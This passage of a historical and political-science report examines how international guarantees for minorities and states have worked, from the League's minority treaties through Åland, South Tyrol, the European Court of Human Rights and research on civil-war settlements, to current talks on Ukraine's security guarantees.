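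Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov insisted in July that nobody could draw up guarantees without Russia, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Ukraine Security Framework Impossible Without Russian Participation* (2026). US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in November that any guarantees would have to be acceptable to Russia. Russia must agree to any negotiated peace, but if it can also veto the details of a guarantee against itself, it can remove whatever would make the guarantee work, much as Germany could withhold the guarantee promised at Munich.

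Some European governments welcomed the American offer but feared that Ukraine would have to make concessions to Russia in return, according to NV's *Trump team’s NATO-style Ukraine security proposal raises cautious hopes in Europe* (2026). Zelensky was more optimistic by 30 November, after meeting NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, in Kyiv. He spoke of "concrete options" that both the Americans and the Europeans had confirmed, but Chronicle.lu's *Ukraine's Zelensky Discusses Security Guarantees With Top Nato Commander* (2026) reports that the next round of talks had no date.

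Ukraine would still prefer full NATO membership, which France, Italy and Britain support. The alliance's secretary general, Mark Rutte, acknowledged in early December that its 32 members had no consensus on admitting Ukraine, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Brüksel'de NATO zirvesi başlıyor! Rubio'dan "savaş yayılıyor" uyarısı*.

American negotiators have asked whether Ukraine would withdraw from Donbas in exchange for NATO membership. The order of the two steps would matter greatly because every NATO member has to approve a new one. If Ukraine withdrew first, a single government could still block its membership. Czechoslovakia gave up its fortified border in October 1938 and was still waiting for the guarantee it had been promised when German troops reached Prague.

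## From minority treaties to individual human rights after 1945

In the autumn of 1933, Haiti asked the League's Assembly for a world convention on the rights of every person, while the Jews of Upper Silesia were waiting for Germany to keep its promise to the League. Haiti's delegate, Antoine Frangulis, was a Greek jurist and the general secretary of a diplomatic academy in Paris. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *All Nations Called On to Guarantee Human Political Rights in Resolution*, his plan would have committed every country, including Germany, to protect life, freedom and equality before the law, and would have provided for an international body to handle the emigration of minorities forced to leave.

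The idea came from André Mandelstam, a former Russian diplomat, who had noticed that parts of the Polish treaty protected more than minorities. Article 2 promised life and liberty to all inhabitants, and Article 7 promised equality to all citizens. According to Dalle Mulle and Bieling's *The Ambivalent Legacy of Minority Protection for Human Rights*, Mandelstam first wanted to extend the whole minority system to all states. After France and Britain opposed this in 1925, he proposed a convention built on those two articles. He thought the great powers would accept it more easily because agitators could not use it to create minority questions where none existed.

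Several delegates spoke warmly of the rights of man, but the Assembly only repeated its hope that states without treaty obligations would treat their minorities as well as the treaties required. Frangulis tried again in 1934, when Poland was asking that every minority in the world get the same protection. JTA reports that Haiti spoke against the Polish plan, which would still have protected only minorities. The Assembly adopted neither proposal.

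A convention for everyone could also have given powerful states a pretext to interfere. In 1937 Mandelstam himself defended Italy's conquest of Ethiopia, partly on the ground that slavery was legal there.

### Why the victors abandoned the treaties

During the Second World War few writers attacked the minority system directly, but according to *Decline of the International Protection of Minority Rights*, most gave it only lukewarm support. The Czechoslovak and Polish governments in exile blamed their German minorities for helping Hitler and wanted them removed. In 1942 Britain accepted the principle of moving them. In December 1944 Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that expulsion would be the most satisfactory and lasting method, because it would leave no mixture of populations to cause trouble.

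Czech and Polish soldiers and militias were already driving Germans out when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met at Potsdam in the summer of 1945. On 2 August the three powers agreed that the Germans remaining in Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary would have to be moved to Germany in "an orderly and humane manner". By 1950 about 12 million Germans had fled or been expelled from Eastern Europe, including Germany's own former eastern provinces. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred thousand to two million. Germans were expelled with little regard for what they had done as individuals, and some of them had opposed the Nazis.

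Germany had murdered most of the region's Jews. Two of the largest groups the treaties had protected were now mostly dead or gone, and Germany, the only state that had sued over minority rights, was occupied.

The states once bound by the minority treaties did not want them restored. At the Paris peace conference in September 1946, Romania's delegate, Gheorghe Tătărescu, accepted international guarantees that applied to everyone but rejected anything "reminiscent of the old minorities Statute". Hungary, with many Hungarians living outside its borders, wanted the states of central and eastern Europe to make special pledges until a general code of human rights was ready. Australia proposed a court of human rights. The peace treaties of 1947 included neither the special pledges nor the court.

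Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania did promise in those treaties to respect human rights, and the treaties provided for commissions to settle disputes. When Britain and the United States accused the three governments of breaches, each refused to appoint its member of the commission. The International Court of Justice, the Permanent Court's successor, held in 1950 that they were obliged to appoint members. But it also held that the UN Secretary-General could not form a commission without them, so an accused government could block the procedure by refusing to appoint anyone.

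The great powers also had reasons to prefer weak duties for themselves. The United States had racial segregation, Britain and France had colonies, and the Soviet Union had labour camps. In the UN Charter they promised to promote human rights, but barred the organisation from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. In 1947 the UN Commission on Human Rights declared that it had no power to act on complaints, so a person who wrote to the United Nations that year had even less chance of a remedy than one who had petitioned the League in 1930.

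### Minorities and the Universal Declaration

UN official John Humphrey's first draft of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights included an article giving minorities a right to their own schools, with a fair share of public money. The final text, which the General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948, does not mention minorities.

Dalle Mulle and Bieling show that this reflected support for assimilation as well as a preference for individual rights over group rights. The Soviet bloc and some Asian and Middle Eastern states wanted to protect minorities against forced assimilation. Most Western and Latin American delegates opposed this, and some argued openly that governments should be free to draw minorities into the majority's culture. A similar coalition removed cultural genocide, the destruction of a group's language and institutions, from the Genocide Convention.

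The Soviet Union championed minorities even though it had deported the Chechens and the Crimean Tatars from their homelands in 1944. Still, rights that sounded neutral did favour the majority, whose children would learn in their own language at ordinary state schools. Albania's Greeks had faced the same problem in 1935.

On the day it adopted the Declaration, the Assembly also said that the United Nations could not "remain indifferent to the fate of minorities" and asked for a study.

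### The legal fate of the treaties

In 1948 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked the Secretariat whether the interwar promises to protect minorities were still in force. The reply, *Study of the Legal Validity of the Undertakings Concerning Minorities* (1950), found that neither the war nor the end of the League had cancelled all of them. War suspends treaties among many states but does not end them. Albania, the Baltic states and Iraq had made their declarations to the League itself, so the League's dissolution suspended their duties until the United Nations chose to take its place, which it had not done.

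A promise remained binding after it lost its guarantor. The Secretariat reasoned that the party owed the promise was already harmed by losing the guarantee and should not lose the promise as well. It noted a counterargument, that the League's guarantee had also protected the bound states from direct pressure by the powers.

The Secretariat concluded that the minority protection system as a whole had ceased to exist between 1939 and 1947. It relied on a narrow doctrine that a treaty can lapse when the circumstances behind it change radically. The League no longer existed, borders and populations had moved, and the Charter had made human rights universal. The Secretariat made exceptions for Finland's agreement with Sweden on the Åland Islands and for the protections that Greece and Turkey had promised at Lausanne.

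The Secretariat's reasoning has weak points. It thought that a state relying on changed circumstances needed the other parties' consent or a ruling by a competent international body, but it cited neither for the system as a whole. It argued that since Poland could expel its Germans, it could also let some stay without minority rights. This assumed, without examination, that the expulsions were lawful. The Secretariat also found that no later decision had replaced the special rights of Poland's Jews, yet its general conclusion covered those rights too. According to a United Nations record, a committee of the Commission on Human Rights thought some of the conclusions might be too broad. In practice the treaties fell out of use without any formal act to end them.

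### The old and new systems compared

Unlike the Universal Declaration, two later treaties were binding. The members of the Council of Europe, founded in 1949, signed the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950. In 1966 the UN General Assembly adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which came into force in 1976.

| | Minority treaties | Covenant of 1966 | European Convention |
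|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Seventeen states and territories | More than 170 states | The 46 members of the Council of Europe |
| Who holds the right | Legally, the other treaty parties or the League | Individuals | Individuals |
| Who may complain | Anyone could petition, but only Council members could open a case | Individuals, if their state accepts complaints, as about two-thirds do | Individuals, against any member state |
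| Who enforces | The League Council, with the accused state's consent, or the Permanent Court | A committee of experts, through non-binding opinions | A court, through binding judgments that governments supervise |

The change in who holds the right mattered because, as the United Nations study of 1947 explained, minorities benefited from the treaties but had no legal claim of their own against the state. If Poland closed a minority school, it legally wronged the other signatories rather than the minority.

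A person can now sue a European government without needing another government to bring the case. Until 1998, states could choose whether to allow this.

But the new systems guarantee less of what minorities had wanted. In the early 1960s, French-speaking parents in Dutch-speaking parts of Belgium complained that their children could not attend state schools in French. In 1968 the European Court of Human Rights held that the Convention's right to education did not include a right to teaching in the parents' language, although it found discrimination on one narrower point. Poland had promised such schooling in its minority treaty wherever a minority was numerous enough.

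### Article 27 of the Covenant

The Covenant cautiously reintroduced minority rights. Article 27 begins "In those States in which ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities exist", wording that lets a government say it has none. France declared on joining that the article did not apply to it. Turkey accepted the article only subject to its own constitution and the Treaty of Lausanne.

Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights says that where minorities exist, their members "shall not be denied the right" to enjoy their culture, practise their religion or use their language together. The drafters gave the right to individuals and worded it as a ban on interference, without promising schools or public money. In 1994 the Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the Covenant, interpreted the article more broadly. It said that a state could not decide for itself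 whether a minority existed, and that protection might require positive measures.

Governments may reject the Committee's opinions, as they could Calonder's in Upper Silesia, but the opinions can still lead to change. Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman in Canada, lost her legal status as an Indian, and with it the right to live on her reserve, when she married a man who was not Indian, although a man who married a non-Indian woman kept his status. In 1981 the Committee found a breach of Article 27, and in 1985 Canada changed the law. Canada was a democracy with a women's movement pressing for the same change, so the opinion probably had more effect there than it would have had in a dictatorship.

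### Retreat or progress?

The historian Mark Mazower's *The Strange Triumph of Human Rights, 1933–1950* (2004) links the UN's commitment to human rights to the wartime decision to give up minority protection. The events of 1947 and 1948 support his view that universal rights appealed to the powers partly because they could proclaim them without accepting enforceable duties.

Other scholars and jurists have seen a gain in equality. Hersch Lauterpacht, whose draft bill of rights influenced the Universal Declaration, wrote in 1945 that a universal bill would remove the bound states' main objection to the minority treaties. It would also answer the complaint of members of the majority who resented having no international body of their own to turn to. The jurist Juliusz Makarewicz, the main author of Poland's criminal code, hated the Polish treaty for this reason. Dalle Mulle and Bieling add that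 Mazower draws too sharp a contrast, because the treaties already contained the rights of all inhabitants that Mandelstam wanted to extend.

Mazower is convincing about why the powers chose universal rights, but less convincing about what that choice eventually produced. Western European governments accepted enforceable duties through a court that individuals could at first reach only if their state allowed it. Elsewhere, his description remained accurate for much longer.

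### The partial return after 1989

When Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union broke up, European governments again feared that mistreated minorities would lead to war. In 1992 they created the post of High Commissioner on National Minorities at what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The title uses "on" rather than "for" because the Commissioner's task is to prevent conflict, not to represent minorities. The Commissioner does not take individual complaints. The first holder, the former Dutch foreign minister Max van der Stoel, visited governments and minority leaders, mostly in confidence, and sent written recommendations.

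The Council of Europe's Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities came into force in 1998. It covers schools, languages and public life, but qualifies many duties with phrases such as "as far as possible". Experts review reports from each state, and individuals cannot bring complaints under it. France and Turkey have not signed it, and Greece has signed but not ratified it.

The European Union had more leverage. In 1993 it made "respect for and protection of minorities" a condition for joining. Existing members such as France and Greece faced no equivalent test, an inequality much like that of 1919.

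In *Ethnic Politics in Europe* (2004), the political scientist Judith Kelley compared how these institutions influenced policy in Estonia, Latvia, Slovakia and Romania. She found that persuasion alone rarely changed policy where domestic opposition was strong, but that governments often complied when membership of the EU or another institution depended on it. The institutions' advice still mattered because it told governments what they had to change.

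Latvia, for example, restricted citizenship after independence mainly to pre-war citizens and their descendants, which left some 700,000 people, mostly Russian speakers, without it. Van der Stoel recommended from 1993 that children born in Latvia to stateless parents should be able to become citizens. Parliament agreed only in 1998, after Latvia had been left out of the first group of countries to begin EU membership talks, and voters confirmed the change in a referendum. Russia was also applying economic pressure, so the prospect of EU membership does not fully explain the change.

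The EU could use membership as leverage only before granting it, as with the recognition of Romania in 1880. Latvia joined in 2004 and later moved its Russian-language schools towards teaching in Latvian. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the changes for state and private schools. Latvia had a serious argument, since Soviet rule had left many residents unable to speak the national language. But the judgments show how much protection has narrowed since the Albanian schools opinion. Romania and Slovakia kept many of the minority rights they had adopted, partly because ethnic Hungarian parties joined their governments.

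### What a complaint to Strasbourg achieves

The European Court, in Strasbourg, rejects most applications without a judgment on their merits. Applicants who win usually receive money, and the state must also correct the problem for them and, where necessary, change its laws. The Committee of Ministers, made up of member governments, supervises whether states comply. It closes a "leading" case, one that exposes a wider problem, only when reforms seem adequate to prevent a repeat.

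According to the Council of Europe's *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions of the European Court* (2026), the Committee of Ministers closed 949 cases in 2025. Of these, 194 were leading cases, up from 161 the year before. Romania had 146 cases closed, the most of any member, and Ukraine had 97 despite the war. This is far more redress than League petitioners ever obtained.

However, 526 of the 1,162 leading cases still open against member states, or about 45 per cent, had been waiting for more than five years. That share overstates how often governments ignore judgments, because difficult cases accumulate while easy ones leave the list, and reforms are under way in some of the old ones. Governments usually pay compensation faster, but in 691 cases the Committee had received no confirmation of payment more than six months after the deadline.

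Two of the cases that have been hardest to resolve concern minorities. In 2009 the Court ruled for Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish. Neither man could stand for Bosnia's three-member presidency because the constitution reserves it for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Bulgaria has been under supervision since 2006 for refusing to register an association of its Macedonian minority. Both cases were still open in 2025. A government can pay a minority's members at little cost, but it can lose votes by sharing power with them or recognizing them as a group.

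Governments can also refuse to comply. Turkey was still holding the philanthropist Osman Kavala at the end of 2025, six years after the Court called for his release. Azerbaijan, with 397 open cases, stopped sending information in March 2025. Turkey had paid Titina Loizidou, the Greek Cypriot landowner, in 2003, five years after the Court set the sum, but at the time it hoped to open EU membership talks.

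The Council of Europe's final sanction is expulsion, which it used against Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. At the end of 2025 Russia had 3,025 judgments outstanding, almost 44 per cent of the Committee's total, and owed more than €3 billion. People in Russia can no longer complain to the Court about anything their government has done since 16 September 2022.

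## Two guarantees that lasted, and what research says about the conditions

The Åland Islands lie in the Baltic between Sweden and Finland. In 1920 about 20,000 people lived there, nearly all Swedish-speaking. Sweden had lost Åland and Finland to Russia in 1809. As the Russian empire collapsed in 1917, island leaders decided to seek reunion with Sweden, and more than 7,000 islanders signed a petition that December. Sweden supported them, Finland refused to give up the islands, and the dispute went to the new League of Nations.

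A century later, the Åland islanders still speak Swedish and govern themselves under Finnish sovereignty. In *The implementation of an international Decision at the Local Level*, Jansson (2020) calls Åland the only element of the League's minority system to survive the League. However, the promises made at Lausanne also remain in force.

### Åland under the League

Three League rapporteurs visited Stockholm, Helsinki and Åland, and reported in April 1921 that Finland's sovereignty over the islands was beyond dispute. They also thought the islanders had good reason to fear losing their language. On 24 June the Council decided that Åland belonged to Finland, and three days later it approved guarantees that Finland and Sweden had negotiated. Schools would teach in Swedish, newcomers would wait five years before voting in local elections, and islanders could buy back land sold to outsiders. In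 October ten states agreed to keep the islands unfortified and neutral in wartime.

Spiliopoulou (2025) treats Åland's autonomy, language protection and demilitarization as parts of one settlement. Finland kept its territory, and Sweden no longer had to fear a fortress close to Stockholm. The islanders had wanted neither Finnish rule nor autonomy, but they gained more protection than almost any other minority in Europe.

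The islands' assembly could appeal to the League Council, but only through the Finnish government, which would add its own comments. According to Jansson, the assembly never appealed, probably because it saw little chance of success. It had plenty of complaints. Between 1922 and 1951 Finnish presidents vetoed nearly a fifth of its laws. The assembly also wanted newcomers to wait five years before they could buy land freely, but Finland answered that the 1921 agreement did not require this. The islands had no working law on buying back land until 1938.

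Finnish law gave the assembly a more useful safeguard, since parliament could not change the autonomy act or the guarantees without the assembly's consent. In 1938 Finland and Sweden wanted to fortify the islands, and Finland asked the islanders to accept military service. The assembly would not agree. The next year Finland offered the five-year land rule to win it over, and the assembly accepted the rule but still rejected military service.

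The League was less help. In 1939, 10,786 islanders, about 96 per cent of the adults then present, signed a petition against fortification. The League's Secretary-General could not formally accept it because it had not come from the Finnish government. The Soviet Union stopped the fortification plan that summer for its own strategic reasons.

After the war Åland's assembly asked again for reunion with Sweden, and Sweden declined to reopen the question. Early drafts of a new autonomy act committed Finland to seek a new international guarantee. The Soviet Union objected to that guarantee and to the old right of appeal, which Finland repealed in 1951. By then Sweden and Finland had each confirmed that Finland's obligations of 1921 still applied. The new act gave the islanders a kind of regional citizenship. Today, according to nordics.info's *The Åland Islands*, newcomers need five years' residence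 and a fair command of Swedish to vote locally or own property. The treaty that brought Finland into the European Union in 1995 protects the arrangement.

Finland joined NATO in April 2023 and Sweden followed in March 2024. Finland did not ask to change Åland's status when it joined, and the alliance's promise of mutual defence covers the islands like the rest of the country. Sweden's original reason for wanting them disarmed no longer applies, since they belong to an ally. Some Finns argue that an undefended archipelago is a danger to both countries. They also object to the Russian consulate in Mariehamn, the islands' capital, which Moscow obtained under a 1940 treaty to monitor demilitarization. Many islanders see demilitarization as part of their identity, as they did in 1938.

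Jansson attributes the survival of the Åland settlement mostly to Finland's respect for law, Sweden's restraint and the Soviet veto on fortification. She thinks it would not have lasted as long if there had been more islanders or if Sweden had backed them. Her explanation is persuasive for the years after 1922, when the League did almost nothing for Åland. But the League's earlier decision had given both governments terms they could accept without a war, and those terms became part of Finnish law. Finland also had domestic reasons to comply. About one in nine of its people spoke Swedish, many of them in influential positions, and Åland was so small that its privileges placed little burden on the majority.

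### South Tyrol from 1946 to 1992

In 1939 Hitler and Mussolini made South Tyrol's German-speakers choose between moving to Germany and staying without any protection against assimilation. *Autonomy Report South Tyrol 2025* (Carlà, Engl and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86 per cent chose to leave, but that the war kept most of them at home.

Austria hoped to recover South Tyrol in 1946, but the Allies left it with Italy. On 5 September the Austrian foreign minister, Karl Gruber, and the Italian prime minister, Alcide De Gasperi, signed an agreement in Paris that promised German-speakers equal rights, their own schools and self-government. It did not specify which area would govern itself. In 1948 Italy combined South Tyrol with the Italian-speaking province of Trentino, which gave Italian-speakers a majority in the regional parliament, and granted South Tyrol very limited powers. Italian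 workers moved in to take jobs in industry and the public sector, while many German-speakers emigrated. In 1957, 35,000 people demonstrated for autonomy separate from Trentino.

The Allies had occupied Austria until 1955, so for the first nine years it could do little as a protector. In 1960 its foreign minister, Bruno Kreisky, took the dispute to the United Nations. The General Assembly unanimously called on the two countries to negotiate but did not rule on who was right. On the night of 11 June 1961 South Tyrolean separatists blew up power pylons across the province, and a worker was killed. About twenty people died in the violence of the 1960s. Italy sent in troops and police, but it also set up a commission of nineteen members, eight of them from the German- and Ladin-speaking minorities. (Ladin is a small Romance language of the Alps.)

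The commission's work led in 1969 to the "Package", a list of 137 measures for the province. The main German-speaking party accepted it by a slim majority. A new autonomy statute in 1972 gave the province broad powers and each language group a share of public jobs in proportion to its size. Joint commissions, with equal numbers of members from the Italian state and the local authorities, draft the detailed rules.

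Italy and Austria also agreed on a timetable that dealt directly with the commitment problem. Italy wanted Austria to declare the dispute settled, and Austria would do so only after Italy had carried out the measures it had promised the South Tyroleans. Austria made the declaration in 1992, 23 years after the Package. In 1880, by contrast, the powers had recognized Romania first and trusted it to emancipate its Jews later.

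### The reform of 2026

Italian courts reduced some of these powers after the dispute closed in 1992. A 2001 constitutional reform was meant to strengthen the regions, but Italy's Constitutional Court then interpreted national powers over competition, civil law and the environment as limits on South Tyrol's own. The Austrian cabinet paper *Südtirol; Notenwechsel mit Italien betreffend eine geplante Revision des Autonomiestatuts* (Bundeskanzleramt, 2026) describes the province's powers as hollowed out.

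Negotiations on restoring the powers began in 2023. The Austrian foreign ministry's report to parliament, *Südtirol Autonomieentwicklung 2021* (BMEIA, 2026), describes the resulting law's passage through both houses of the Italian parliament. The Senate gave its final approval on 13 May 2026 by 129 votes to none, with 48 abstentions, and the law appeared in Italy's official gazette on 8 June. It restores powers over trade, public contracts and provincial staff, and adds new ones over planning and the environment. Future changes that reduce recognized standards of autonomy will need the consent of the region's elected assemblies.

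The law also loosens some protections. Newcomers must now wait two years instead of four to vote in provincial elections, and the rules on how language groups share seats in government are more flexible. Italian-speakers, who make up about 27 per cent of the province, had asked for such changes. In the provincial assembly, 21 of the 30 German- and Ladin-speaking members and all five Italian-speakers approved the reform.

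Italy has to notify Austria of changes that affect the protections of 1992. The Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, wrote to the Austrian chancellor on 16 March, and he replied on 31 March. Austria had quietly pressed for years for the powers to be restored. A member of Austria's lower house explained that South Tyrol's governor had asked Austria to act only when he expressly requested it (Nationalrat, 2025).

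Austria could not force Italy to act. Italy had about seven times as many people, and in 1967 it blocked Austria's talks with the European Economic Community over the violence. But Austria could keep the dispute open, embarrass Italy at the United Nations and refuse to declare the matter settled. Politics within Italy also helped. A centre-left government under Aldo Moro took office in 1963 and was readier to negotiate, and the South Tyroleans had a disciplined party of their own. Italy gained a quiet border and an end to the bombings. The province's leaders might have won some autonomy without Austria, but Italy probably would not have carried out the 137 measures so fully if nobody had been waiting to check them.

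Austria also stopped asking for the territory. Its government still says that the South Tyroleans have a right to self-determination, but regards autonomy as the way they exercise that right. In July 2026 the parliament debated a motion from opposition members for a clearer Austrian stand on self-determination (Nationalrat, 2026). If the government adopted that position, Italy would have a reason to treat Austria's protection as a territorial claim.

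### Walter on civil war settlements

Case histories can suggest which conditions matter, but a careful writer can usually find a reason for any outcome, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many cases. Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), the best-known study of outside guarantees, examined all 41 civil wars that met her criteria and ended between 1940 and 1990.

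She argued that civil wars are harder to settle than wars between states because the two sides have to merge or disband their armies. Once a rebel force has handed in its weapons, it can neither enforce the deal nor defend itself. Even a small risk of attack during this period may lead it to keep fighting rather than disarm.

Walter counted a settlement as successful if it came from real bargaining, left both sides intact and ended the war for at least five years. She rated an outside guarantee weak if it was only a public promise, moderate if the guarantor sent at least 500 soldiers, and strong if at least 10,000.

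| Wars | Settled | Fought to a victory |
|---|---:|---:|
| With an outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Serious talks, no guarantee | 2 | 9 |
| No serious talks | 0 | 24 |

The fairest comparison is among the 17 wars with serious talks, because a guarantor can hardly guarantee a deal that isn't being negotiated. If guarantors had picked six of these wars at random, the chance that all six ended in a settlement would have been 28 in 12,376, or about 1 in 440. Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation, though it was not the main concern.

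Other factors explained less. Longer and bloodier wars, and wars in which neither side could advance, were somewhat more likely to end in a settlement. Ethnic wars were no harder to settle than others. Mediation made little difference, and half the successful settlements had no direct mediator. Walter thought the British mediator in Rhodesia, Lord Carrington, mattered less than the 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers deployed as part of the deal.

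She set three conditions for a believable guarantee. The guarantor needs an interest of its own in keeping the promise, enough force to punish whichever side breaks the agreement, and some way of showing its resolve, such as troops near the places where the fighters disarm. She also found that outside and inside protection could partly replace each other. The outside guarantee for Sudan's 1972 settlement was little more than the Ethiopian emperor's word, but the settlement gave the south its own government and half the posts in the army's southern command. In Lebanon, 14,000 American troops backed the vague settlement of 1958.

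The findings are less solid than they look in the table. Only six wars had a guarantee, and all six settled, which created problems when Walter used statistical regression to weigh several causes at once. One of the six is Lebanon in 1976, although heavy fighting returned to Beirut within two years and historians usually date the war to 1975–1990. Two wars, in Colombia and Yemen, settled without guarantees. Walter's after-the-fact explanation, which may be right, is that neither side there had an organized army of its own to disband.

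Some of the successes also protected people only briefly. The Ethiopian emperor lost his throne in 1974, and Sudan's civil war resumed in 1983 when the president abolished the south's self-government. Rhodesia became Zimbabwe in 1980, and from 1983, after the Commonwealth force had left, the new government's soldiers killed thousands of Ndebele civilians. The settlement still counts as a success by Walter's measure because the war she studied was over.

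In her later book, *Committing to Peace*, which covers wars up to 1992, Walter put more weight on combining the two kinds of protection, arguing that fighters carry out a deal when they have both outside security guarantees and a guaranteed share of power. In *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America*, Mark Peceny and William Stanley argued that Central American fighters gave up their weapons without forceful guarantees because they had come, with international help, to accept elections and human rights. Nicaragua fits their argument fairly well. Walter counted it as a guaranteed settlement, but the outside force consisted of 260 unarmed UN observers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers.

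### Fortna on peacekeepers

In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), Virginia Page Fortna examined whether peace lasts longer when peacekeepers are present. She measured the duration of ceasefires in civil wars from 1989 to 1999. She also interviewed government and rebel leaders in Mozambique and Sierra Leone, which had peacekeepers, and in Bangladesh, which had a similar conflict without them.

Fortna first examined where the United Nations sends peacekeepers, because those sent only to easy places would look effective even if they did nothing. She found that they tend to go where peace is most fragile, so a simple comparison of places with and without them understates their effect. After allowing for this, she estimated that they reduce the risk of another war by more than half.

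Missions that relied on the two sides' consent did about as well as missions with authority to use force. Most peacekeepers could not have beaten either army, so Fortna looked for other ways they help. They can establish who fired first, stop an accident from growing into a battle, and give moderate leaders an excuse not to retaliate. Aid that depends on good behaviour gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. Calonder did some of the same work in Upper Silesia.

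Her results are the best evidence that an outsider's presence helps, but they are not proof, because two sides that agree to let peacekeepers in may want peace more than others do, and no statistic fully measures that. She also measured whether war came back, which is only weak evidence of whether a minority kept its schools or land.

### How often allies keep their word

One would expect governments to keep promises to allies more often than promises to a minority, because allies can offer something in return. In 2000, Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell checked what each alliance treaty required in wars from 1816 to 1944, and found that states had kept their promises about 75 per cent of the time. Earlier counts had suggested that allies joined a war only about a quarter of the time, but the three researchers thought those counts were unfair because many treaties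 apply only to particular enemies or regions.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the count to 2003 and found that states honoured 50 per cent of their commitments. The rate was 66 per cent before 1945 and only 22 per cent afterwards. States honoured promises to defend an ally less often than promises to stay neutral, as one would expect, since staying neutral demands much less of a state.

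FFI, Norway's defence research institute, discusses a study in which the United States honoured none of its alliance commitments after 1945, although most of its alliances survived. This does not show that alliances became nearly worthless, because the count leaves out allies that nobody dared to attack. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* reports that reliability depends on the strategic situation and the opportunities to back out, not on whether the ally is a democracy. That matches Britain's attitude to defending Belgium, which depended on who was likely to invade.

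### Jenne and Kuperman on the protected group

In *Ethnic Bargaining* (2007), Erin Jenne argued that a minority's demands depend less on how badly the government treats it than on how much help its leaders expect from abroad. Minorities with a strong backer ask for more even when the government treats them well, while those without one settle for less even under discrimination.

Her cases include the Sudeten Germans, whose demands grew as Germany's support did. Serbia in the 1990s offers a sharper contrast, between the Hungarians of Vojvodina and the Albanians of Kosovo, who both lost much of their autonomy under Slobodan Milošević. Hungary gave Vojvodina's Hungarians little encouragement to break away, and they never took up arms. Kosovo's Albanians came to expect much more outside help, and a guerrilla movement eventually fought for independence.

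The two groups also differed in other ways. Albanians were about nine-tenths of Kosovo's people and suffered much harsher repression, while Hungarians were a minority even in Vojvodina. In 2007, Jenne, Stephen Saideman and Will Lowe tested the argument with data on minorities around the world. They found that groups that had outside military support or were concentrated in one territory made more extreme demands. Military support may also be a result of extreme demands, because a foreign state may choose to arm groups that are already radical.

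In *Nested Security* (2015), Jenne added that outside mediators have little success with a minority conflict while the states around it are still in dispute. Åland fits this well, because once Sweden accepted the 1921 decision, the islanders had nobody to turn to except Finland.

In *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008), Alan Kuperman argued that promises of protection encourage weak groups to rebel in the hope of rescue, which usually comes too late to stop the state from taking revenge on civilians. He interviewed leaders of the rebellions in Bosnia and Kosovo, his main cases, and concluded that they had expected both reprisals and outside help.

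Critics such as Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams replied that if Kuperman were right, rebellions should have multiplied as governments promised more protection, but they found no such trend. Kuperman also studied few cases, and chose ones in which intervention happened. In Kosovo the Albanians first tried years of peaceful resistance. Many gave up on it after the Bosnian peace talks of 1995 ignored them, so neglect as well as hope of intervention helped cause the rebellion. Moral hazard seems a real danger in some conflicts, but there is no good evidence that it outweighs the protection that guarantees give. It also has little to do with schools and citizenship papers, since a German miner in Katowice who petitioned Calonder was not risking anyone's life.

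### Why the numbers can mislead

All these studies have a selection problem, because guarantors choose their cases. A government may agree to guarantee a deal because it can already see that the deal will hold, and researchers may then credit the guarantee for a peace that would have come anyway. Fortna had enough cases to test for this, but Walter, with six guarantees, could do much less.

States that break promises also choose which guarantees to challenge. Suppose there are 100 guarantees. In 80 of them the guarantor would act nine times out of ten, and in the other 20 only one time in ten. If aggressors challenged all 100, guarantors would honour 74. But aggressors can often tell which guarantees are weak, so they might challenge 2 of the firm ones and 12 of the doubtful ones. The guarantors would then act in about 3 of the 14 cases, and a historian who counted only the challenges would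 report that guarantees hold 21 per cent of the time.

The records of minorities have the same gap, so histories of minority protection probably make guarantees look worse than they were.

### The cases compared

The table scores the outsider most likely to act in each case, such as Turkey for the Turkish Cypriots. The scores are rough judgements of whether each condition was largely present (2), partly present (1), or hardly or not at all present (0). "Gain" means that the state bound by the promise kept benefiting as long as it complied. Romania scores 0 on this condition because it had received its whole reward by 1880.

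| Case | Stake | Strength | Clear breach | On the spot | Access | No rival aims | Gain | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Romania's Jews, 1880–1914 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Failed |
| Belgium, 1870 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Held |
| Belgium, 1914 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Failed |
| Luxembourg, 1914 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Failed |
| Poland's minorities, 1920–34 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Partly held |
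| Upper Silesia, 1922–37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Mostly held |
| Istanbul's Greeks, from 1923 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Failed |
| Muslims of Western Thrace, from 1923 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Partly held |
| Assyrians of Iraq, 1932–33 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Failed |
| Czechoslovakia, 1938–39 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Failed |
| Poland, 1939 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Failed |
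| Turkish Cypriots, 1960–74 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Failed |
| Ukraine, from 1994 (assurances only) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Failed |
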